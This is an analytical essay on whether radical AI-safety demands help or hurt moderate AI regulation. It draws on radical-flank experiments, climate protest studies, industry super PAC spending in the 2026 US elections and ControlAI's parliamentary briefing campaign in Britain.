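The American experiment was probably too small to detect the effect reliably. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, puts the benefit to the peaceful group at 0.5 standard deviations in Britain and 0.16 in America. The American figure is almost the same as the effect Simpson and colleagues found, so Dasch and colleagues may have observed a real effect but had too few people to distinguish it from chance. Kane calculated that an experiment would need 615 people in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, and Dasch and colleagues had about 150. When Kane published the plan for a replication in October 2025, only a tiny pilot was complete, so the question remains open.

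The articles also made it unusually easy to tell the groups apart. In the American version, the campaign had split over tactics. One group, Green Uintah, hung banners outside fracking companies, while the other, Stop Fracking, vandalised the mayor's house. Real newspapers often just report that "protesters" did something.

Moderate groups can also point out how they differ from radicals. In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, reported in *They're going too far*, moderate climate activists won more public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. Holly McCammon and her colleagues found that moderates in the Texas women's movement got politicians to listen by publicly doing the same. The Alliance for Secure AI may have benefited in the same way when it called for "a more measured approach" than the superintelligence ban.

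### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024, in Nature Sustainability) examines the effect in a real campaign rather than an experiment. For a week in November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and brought traffic to a halt. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the fortnight afterwards.

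The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

Even if learning about Just Stop Oil made people more supportive of Friends of the Earth, that would explain only part of the rise in support. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

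The most likely alternative explanation is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which overlapped with the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the summit and the motorway protests. Social Change Lab replies that coverage of the summit should also have increased support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth and not with support for those policies. This argument is reasonable, but it can't replace random assignment. The survey may also have encouraged respondents to contrast the two groups by asking about them back to back.

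People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from zero. There were also hints of polarisation, as awareness of the group tended to go with more support for climate policies among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less among those who did not.

One of Social Change Lab's funders also gives money to disruptive climate groups, and Simpson worked on both this study and the earlier experiments. But an independent team reached a fairly similar conclusion about policy. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, combined opinion surveys with an analysis of media coverage. They found Just Stop Oil had drawn attention to new oil and gas licences and forced politicians to address them,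 without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. They were less sure whether the group had helped or hurt support for the climate movement.

### What happens when people read the news?

Most people learn about protests from the news, so researchers in Britain tested the effects of real articles (Vandeweerdt, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*). They collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years and selected 100, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not.

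Reading an article roughly doubled the share of people who named the environment as one of the country's top problems, from 13 per cent among those who had not read one. The share who supported three environmental policies rose by about 3 points from 47 per cent, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by about 5 points from 54 per cent. These results are preliminary, and the researchers measured them immediately after people read a single article.

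The rise in policy support conflicts with the French experiment, where extreme protests reduced it. Real articles may raise support because they explain the issue as well as describing the disruption. Another possible explanation is that Just Stop Oil, which dominated the coverage, was known more for traffic jams than for serious damage to infrastructure. Neither explanation has been tested. When the British researchers asked twelve colleagues which mattered more, six leaned towards the gain in policy support, one leaned towards the loss of environmentalist identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to judge.

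Public attention to protests usually fades quickly. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the climate. It compared tweets, Google searches and surveys, one with about 500,000 respondents, from before and after each wave began. It also compared counties with many protests to counties with few. Online interest jumped when a wave began but returned to normal within two weeks, and most waves had no measurable effect on people's views or voting intentions.

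The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Views on racial discrimination shifted, though some of that may have been a reaction to the murder rather than the protests. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the 2017 Women's March drew more than 4 million people without consistently changing opinions. In a revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons add that Black Lives Matter increased legislative activity on racial issues, and that protests rarely cause a political backlash unless they turn violent.

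Gethin and Pons did not separate radical groups from moderate ones, so their study can't show whether one helped the other. But a radical group can only change how people see moderate groups while people are paying attention to it. If that attention lasts two weeks, a single protest will do little to help a bill that spends a year in committee.

### Armed groups

Radicals who take up arms have a worse record. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group operating alongside them, 22 succeeded (46 per cent), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60 per cent). With so few campaigns, the difference could be due to chance.

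Campaigns with an armed flank also attracted fewer participants, roughly 50,000 compared with 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, so armed groups may hurt a campaign's chances by frightening ordinary people away. Low turnout may also be the cause, if some activists take up arms because a peaceful campaign has failed to attract a crowd.

Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organised armed violence appears to make nonviolent movements less likely to succeed, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous. The movements studied mostly faced repressive governments, and armed struggle is very different from a march for an AI treaty. The review is mainly useful as evidence against the general claim that a more extreme flank always strengthens moderates.

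### When do moderate groups benefit?

Moderates do best when people can tell them apart from the radicals. The British experiment by Dasch and colleagues, which found the largest benefit, described a peaceful group and a violent one in the same article. The Austrian result suggests moderates can increase the benefit by criticising the radicals, though this may make it harder for the two groups to work together later.

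Timing probably matters too, because people need to have both groups in mind to contrast them. Every experiment that found a benefit presented the groups close together in time. Nobody appears to have tested what happens when people hear about the moderate group weeks after the radical one, although Simpson and colleagues called for such a test.

It is less clear how much depends on whether people already sympathise with the cause. Dasch and colleagues found that sympathetic Americans reacted more strongly to the protesters' tactics. By contrast, the R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* reports that support for Spain's 15-M movement against austerity fell from 65 to 53 per cent when protests turned violent, mostly among people who had not been sympathetic. The findings may differ partly because of what researchers measured. Willingness to donate or march can fall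 further among supporters, because few opponents would have done either anyway.

### From climate campaigns to AI

AI campaigns lack some of the conditions that seem to help moderates. Social Change Lab suggests that the radical flank effect works best in large movements with clearly separate factions. By the end of the M25 protests, 92 per cent of people in its survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades. AI safety groups are newer and their protests are tiny, so most voters probably cannot name one that wants a pause and another that wants audits, let alone compare them.

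The studies also mostly measured support for organisations, while the dispute about AI is largely about bills. Support for Friends of the Earth rose without a matching rise in support for climate policies. If a march for a pause made voters warm to a group that lobbies for audits, the group might find it easier to raise money or get meetings, but an audit bill would not necessarily become more popular. Simonovits's experiments are a closer match for bills.

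The results on blockades and vandalism provide little evidence about whether peaceful AI marches raise or lower support for moderate groups. A march that delays nobody should not cause the resentment that Joly and colleagues found, but it also cannot make other groups' tactics look restrained by comparison. It could still affect moderate groups by making radical demands, but the effect of such demands was too small for Simpson and colleagues to detect.

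Opinions about AI may also be easier to change, because many people have only recently started to form them. People have argued about climate change for decades and already have a picture of its activists, which Joly and colleagues think may have weakened their experiment. The first AI campaigners people hear about could therefore influence them more than another climate protest would, for better or worse.

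The closest historical parallel may be the American anti-abortion movement, where some radical groups stood out for their rhetoric and others used violence. According to Chenoweth and Schock, Deana Rohlinger found that moderate organisations could benefit when more rigid groups used extreme rhetoric, but had to distance themselves when those groups turned to violence. This is weak evidence about AI because it is one case study of a movement with deep religious and partisan roots. But it suggests that radical rhetoric can help moderates in a real political fight, even though the experiments found no clear effect.

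## How can extreme demands discredit a reasonable proposal?

An extreme demand can discredit a moderate proposal when officials cannot tell the two groups of supporters apart, or when opponents convince officials that there is no difference. It can also make genuine public support look manufactured and alarm opponents into spending more. There is some evidence for all of these effects in AI politics, but the largest election campaign against AI regulation seems to have responded more to moderate bills than to demands for a pause.

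### Judging a proposal by its supporters

Congressional aides cover many subjects and have little time for each. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that aides therefore rely on quick signs of credibility and consensus. A proposal far outside current policy can make its backers look unreasonable, and the impression can spread to their allies. Levin thought the image of a window misleads advocates because it hides the risk that trying to widen the range of acceptable policies can narrow it instead.

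Extreme demands can discredit a reasonable proposal when listeners forget who proposed what. Suppose an aide meets ten AI safety groups in a year, and she would rate the proposals from seven of them at 80 out of 100 for seriousness and those from the other three at 10. If she later remembers only that "the AI safety people" came to see her, and not which group said what, every group gets the average, (7 × 80 + 3 × 10) / 10 = 59. The moderate groups lose 21 points and the radical ones gain 49, so the moderates have more reason than the radicals to distinguish themselves.

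Levin thought that effective organisations in Washington more often collect small wins, which are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for next time. His example was the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It authorised officials to collect information about frontier models, and he expected later rules to build on that. But this win proved easy to reverse when Trump revoked the order.

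Akash, another AI policy advocate, disagreed about what damages credibility. Akash had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none complained about radical ideas. They disliked visitors who were uninformed, wasted their time or did not know which committee had to approve a request. Many were curious about the more speculative dangers of AI.

These conversations are useful but not strong evidence, because they were informal and an official who had already written off AI safety advocates was less likely to agree to a meeting. Levin also replied that the two problems go together, because an unusual demand takes more explaining and often involves more complicated procedure. Congress can amend an export-control law more easily than it can create an agency to license AI models.

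Levin admitted he knew of little systematic evidence for either side. The experiments on radical flanks tested members of the public, not officials, so they do not settle the question.

### "Bombing datacenters"

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, wrote in TIME that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. He called for an international ban on the largest training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre by airstrike.

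Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme AI policy. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a milder idea look more reasonable. At other times people used it as proof that AI safety advocates want crazy things and should be ignored, and often as a sign that these advocates do not understand politics. The same article therefore seems to have produced both contrast and assimilation, although Levin thought it did more harm than good.

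The short version also leaves out the treaty and the governments, so someone who knows only that phrase might think Yudkowsky wanted activists to plant bombs. Even campaigners who choose their words carefully can't control which of them other people remember.

Levin worried about demands that particular governments or companies take drastic action. But he approved of the one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, and of Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google and speak openly about the danger. A campaigner who accepts his argument could therefore talk about extinction while asking only for audits.

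Akash replied that industry and its allies make almost any rule sound radical or authoritarian. If they will call an audit law a government takeover anyway, moderates gain little by silencing the people who want a pause. Levin answered that anyone can use this argument to dismiss any criticism. He added that funding and the approval of their friends give groups with radical demands their own incentives to play down practical constraints.

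They could both be right. Opponents can always make the accusation, but a real quotation makes it easier to believe. Republican senators could see that Cruz was wrong to blame left-wing groups for the opposition to his moratorium, but a sponsor whose ally has talked about airstrikes has a harder time rebutting an accusation of extremism.

### The "doomer" label

"Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks that AI may destroy humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had criticised "AI doomers" before the industry launched its main super PAC, according to Fortune (2025). The word describes a belief about risk, whatever policies the person supports. It applies both to an engineer who wants companies to report accidents because she fears extinction and to someone who wants to ban superintelligence, so it can make the two look alike without anyone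 arguing that they are.

The label works best on an audience that finds the fear ridiculous. In 2023, most American voters already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the label may do more damage among officials and investors than among the public.

Opponents can also associate regulation with an unpopular politician. In the 2026 Senate race in Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement supporting the Republican Roger Marshall. It promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Sanders sponsors the superintelligence ban, but the same warning could be used against an audit law. Marshall lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the race, so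 his defeat is weak evidence of whether the tactic works.

Industry campaigners often attack regulation without mentioning the doomers. In 2025 the leaders of the main super PAC attacked New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, they called it an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. They could have made the same objections even if nobody had ever called for a pause.

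### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Violence gives opponents much stronger material than a magazine article does. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that named other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people for shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

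Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group on Discord over about two years. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

The suspect posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum over two years, fewer than two a month. The messages do not show that PauseAI encouraged him or knew what he might do. But an opponent can mention them in one sentence, while PauseAI needs several to explain why they mean so little. A group that wants only incident reports might then have to answer questions about PauseAI as well as its own proposal.

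Transformer describes no official or company using the attack as an argument against a moderate AI bill, but its article appeared the same month, too early to judge the political effect. Moderate policy kept some bipartisan support, since members of both parties backed the FRONTIER Act three months after the attack. Such bills may still have lost some supporters because of it, but legislators who decide to avoid the subject seldom say why.

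People also disagree about whether campaigning makes violence more likely. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Transformer argues that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not led to the attacks on oil executives that this reasoning would predict. It also argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do. It found that people who worked on AI quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside the field joked about it or cheered. Some of the hostility towards AI executives clearly comes from people who have little to do with the AI safety movement.

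### Shared funders and staff

Separate groups are harder to tell apart when they share donors and employees. Many AI safety organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed much of its money towards the dangers of advanced AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, committed fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. The fraud had nothing to do with AI policy, but Leicht recalls that the scandal also hurt AI safety.

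The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed AI safety groups' public messages as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Transformer also quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Leicht says that Trump officials track the groups' funding, but names none of these officials and gives no example of advice they rejected because of it.

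A donor who funds only research on audits can look like a billionaire with an agenda, even if nobody makes radical demands. If the same donor also funds protests with radical demands, the suspicion grows, because opponents can trace the research and the protests to one source. Leicht therefore wants funders of expert policy work to stay clearly away from movement-building.

Staff can create the same link. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should go to AI laboratories across the country and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The centre said such statements did not reflect its values.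 It could quickly distance itself from one employee, but it would find it much harder to distance itself from a movement whose members it had never hired.

### When support looks manufactured

Leicht argues in a 2025 essay that legislators treat a vocal group as a sample of a much larger public. If 5,000 people contact a legislator without prompting, hundreds of thousands more may feel the same way. If an organisation found, trained and directed those 5,000, the legislator may conclude that they are the whole movement. Campaigners would then have weakened existing support by trying to organise it.

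This argument is stronger for salience than for opinion. A legislator who suspects that the callers are not typical can check the polls, which show large majorities for AI safeguards. Polls are much worse at measuring how many people will remember the issue when they vote, which is what the calls seem to reveal.

Leicht also doubts that a mass movement can keep asking for the right things. A campaign built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been making an unworkable demand by 2025. Specialists can change their minds quickly, but supporters may see a change of policy as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. He expects other causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to gradually take over the movement. Moderate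 groups would then have to explain demands that no longer had much to do with safety.

He knows the research on radical flanks and accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two groups as clearly separate. But he thinks a movement that AI safety funders deliberately create could not meet that condition. His reading of the experiments is sensible, but it does not cover movements that grow without those funders, as many local campaigns against data centres have.

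Sherman objected strongly to the essay. He thought it wrong for a small group of experts to decide who may learn and speak about a danger to their families, and he doubted that any mass movement had ever succeeded without simple messages. Leicht replied that he opposed the strategic creation of a movement, not people forming their own views and campaigning on them. He argued that if public concern is genuine, nobody needs to build a movement.

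The distinction in that reply is awkward, because Mothers Against Drunk Driving had a founder, a strategy and particular laws in mind, and its members still meant what they said. Voters are also entitled to ask for a policy that specialists find inconvenient, so moderates cannot expect everyone else to stay quiet for the sake of an audit bill. Leicht's prediction could still be right, because people can make the bill harder to pass even when they have every right to make their demands.

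Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. He cites Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on child sexual abuse material. If one such group embarrasses itself, opponents will find it harder to blame AI safety organisations in general.

Industry has the same credibility problem. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported in October 2025 that Build American AI, an offshoot of the main industry super PAC, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group does not have to disclose its donors and organises "grassroots" opposition to stricter rules. Officials who discount organised support have reason to discount this opposition too.

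### Did radical demands provoke Leading the Future?

Extreme demands can also frighten opponents into organising. The most obvious possible example is Leading the Future, an industry super PAC that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding. It wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override state laws. Nearly all the money it has reported came from four people: Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.

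Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction helped provoke it. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) reported that the super PAC's backers wanted to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity. The group has also campaigned against candidates who support data centre moratoriums, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

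But the timing of the super PAC's launch fits a response to moderate bills better than a response to the pause letter. The open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023, more than two years before the launch. In between, California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and Anthropic began to endorse other state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, thinks the super PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's support for such laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that "absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he did not think any of it would necessarily have happened. A trade group's leader has some interest in blaming a company that disagrees with the rest of its industry, but the network's choice of targets supports his view. By Citation Needed's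 count, the network spent $8.2 million on attacking candidates, essentially all of it against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

The founders also copied a campaign that had nothing to do with extinction. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, according to Piper (2026) in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in that campaign too. A rich industry that fears regulation will evidently spend heavily on elections even without a doomsday movement to provoke it.

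The White House seems to have opposed an AI transparency bill in Utah without needing an extreme demand as a reason. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop the bill early in 2026. Transparency is among the mildest requirements anyone proposes for AI companies. The administration was campaigning against state AI rules in general, so a milder bill would probably not have satisfied it.

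Moderate bills would therefore probably have drawn most of this opposition anyway. It is harder to say whether talk of extinction made the donors give more. The bills and the talk of extinction are also connected, because many people write moderate bills out of the same fear that leads others to demand a pause. Without PauseAI, that fear would still have been part of the debate, and donors who wanted to defeat it would still have had reason to give.

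Alarm also led donors to fund the other side, including Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. By late June 2026, groups on that side had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by Leading the Future and its allies, according to Rogelberg.

### The 2026 elections

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the industry's advertisements may have made no difference.

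Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode supports regulation, but a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news story that Encode reposted.

The table shows the main sums in that primary and in some of the closest general-election races. The figures come from White and from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

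| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
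| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but the table does not support so strong a claim. It was a good year for Democrats, and most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. South Carolina is the best evidence that industry money can hurt a candidate, because Annie Andrews used Graham's industry backing to call her "Data Center Darline", though Andrews might have won without the nickname.

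Piper argues that the cryptocurrency playbook failed because voters pay attention to AI, whereas few cared about cryptocurrency. Kovacevich doubts that AI is a priority for voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen the fastest. The advertisements also suggest that AI is not a priority for voters. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to fight Trump. Their spending still became an issue in the campaign. Voters may dislike AI companies trying to choose their representatives even if they don't think much about AI policy.

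That dislike also extended to the companies' rivals. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them, although he agreed with most of what Anthropic's side wanted. Even though Public First had supported a moderate law rather than a pause, its money still looked like outside interference.

By autumn the industry had lost some of its enthusiasm for political spending. According to Yildirim, Brockman and his wife had given half of the $50 million they promised, and The New York Times reported that after intense criticism he would not give the rest. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

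None of these races tested whether voters punish a candidate for radical AI demands, because the candidate the industry attacked hardest had written a moderate law. The results also cannot show how many legislators decided not to write such a law. Kovacevich thinks the spending was partly meant to warn other politicians that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. A legislator who watched the New York primary could take that warning from Bores's defeat, or could notice that the winner had co-sponsored the same law.

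## How do legislators and their staff respond to pressure and to radical demands?

Experiments in US state legislatures show that messages from constituents can change how legislators vote, but those experiments involved ordinary measures, such as a workplace smoking ban. No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing a radical demand changes legislators' support for a moderate bill. The most useful evidence on radical demands comes from Britain, where by May 2026, 125 legislators had signed a statement that mentions human extinction. The campaign behind the statement has led to debates and a draft bill, but no law.

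### Do politicians know what voters want?

Many politicians misjudge public opinion. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 US politicians, mostly at state level, and compared their guesses about local opinion with constituents' actual views. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans did so the most. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear more from conservative citizens. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found a similar error among 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

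Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior congressional aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that they, too, often misjudged opinion in their own districts. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate. Aides also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. In one experiment, aides who imagined receiving letters about a bill were more likely to think the letters represented local opinion if they came from employees of a large company than if they came from ordinary constituents.

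None of these surveys asked about AI. If politicians make the same error about AI, a Republican legislator may not realise how many Republican voters want safeguards. Sending legislators the polls often fails to correct such errors. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 US legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on an online dashboard. Only 11 per cent did so, and their later guesses were no more accurate.

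Polls can influence legislators when they concern an imminent vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave half the members of New Mexico's House of Representatives the results of a poll in their own district about a spending proposal. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. A national poll on AI safeguards is more like the dashboard than the New Mexico poll, because it does not show what voters in a legislator's district think about a particular bill.

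### Do calls and emails change votes?

Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) tested whether emails from the public change how legislators vote. Health groups in New Hampshire that wanted smoke-free workplaces asked their supporters to email some state legislators, chosen at random. The emails raised support on a crucial vote by about 20 percentage points. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls about an anti-bullying bill raised support by about 12 points.

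These are large effects, but a member of New Hampshire's House represents only about 3,300 people, compared with more than 700,000 for a member of the US House, so a handful of emails stands out. Neither campaign faced lobbying comparable to the AI industry's, and both asked for moderate laws. Still, the results are consistent with the fight over the AI moratorium.

Professional lobbying does not reliably have the same effect. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments in which advocacy groups lobbied randomly chosen members of two state legislatures, and found no effect on the members' behaviour.

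Donating to campaigns can make it easier to meet senior officials. Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. When the group described these members as campaign donors, senior officials attended three to four times as often as when it described them only as constituents. So a volunteer who wants an audit law is likely to meet a junior aide, while a super PAC's donor may meet the legislator.

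### What politicians notice about a protest

Politicians seem to pay most attention to how many people protest and whether they agree with each other. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration. They varied the protesters' worthiness (how respectable they seemed), unity, numbers and commitment, four qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought made protest effective. Numbers and unity had the strongest effects. Politicians who saw a large or united demonstration thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act, though their existing views still strongly influenced their responses.

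The London march of February 2026 was small, and it may also have lacked unity because the marchers had such different concerns. Following Elmore's advice to build a broad coalition can therefore make a protest larger but less united, unless everyone agrees on one demand.

Unity also complicates the radical flank argument. Moderate groups gain the most public support when people can see how they differ from radicals, but a politician who sees the two groups arguing may conclude that people worried about AI don't know what they want. Wouters and Walgrave varied how much protesters agreed within a single demonstration, so their experiment does not show whether disagreement between organisations has the same effect.

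PauseAI, an international group separate from PauseAI US, bases part of its strategy on Tilly's theory. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes argue that policy experts can supply the arguments while organised voters show that people care. They also argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies. That is a good reason to choose a simple demand, but it doesn't favour "pause" over "test before release", which is about as simple.

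Their main example is a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026. According to their essay's summary, an MEP agreed with PauseAI but "could not act without public support". Later in the essay, Bricmont agreed with the group's stance but asked for more public support, which may mean only that she wanted more help. Her remark fits Elmore's case for outside pressure, but it is weak evidence either way, because politicians often encourage sympathetic campaigners and the essay is an appeal for funding.

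### Emails about AI to state legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few field experiments on how legislators respond to messages about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), they worked with a non-profit to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information or a more basic message, and presented AI as either an ethical or an economic issue. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to policy resources or signed up for a webinar.

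In the emails Schiff and Schiff sent to legislators, stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30 per cent, and neither clearly did better than the other. Whether the email was about ethics or economics also made little difference. A campaigner without a technical report may therefore get a legislator's attention with a well-chosen story. But clicking a link does not commit a legislator to anything, and Schiff and Schiff sent their emails before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political subject. They also did not test a message demanding a pause.

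### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began briefing legislators in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs accounted for 42 per cent of the briefings and members of the House of Lords for 35 per cent. The rest were for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

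ControlAI asked legislators to sign a short statement that combines an alarming warning with a moderate proposal. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It then calls on the UK to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator could sign without believing that extinction is likely or supporting a ban.

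*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 125 legislators had signed by May 5, 2026. The campaign had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support it signed after one. This is an impressive result for about three full-time staff, but the percentage excludes politicians who declined a meeting, who were probably less sympathetic.

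García Martínez writes that the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 to 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. This pattern is consistent with a preference cascade, but García Martínez also credits the speed of AI development and scandals over sexualised deepfakes, which could have made legislators more receptive without any campaign.

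The essay by lgonza, who belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. ControlAI staff founded that community and commented on a draft of the essay. The ranking includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs, although some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. According to the essay, 93 of ControlAI's 125 supporters sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, which implies about 46 MPs. The table uses the essay's figures to compare MPs only.

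| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 |
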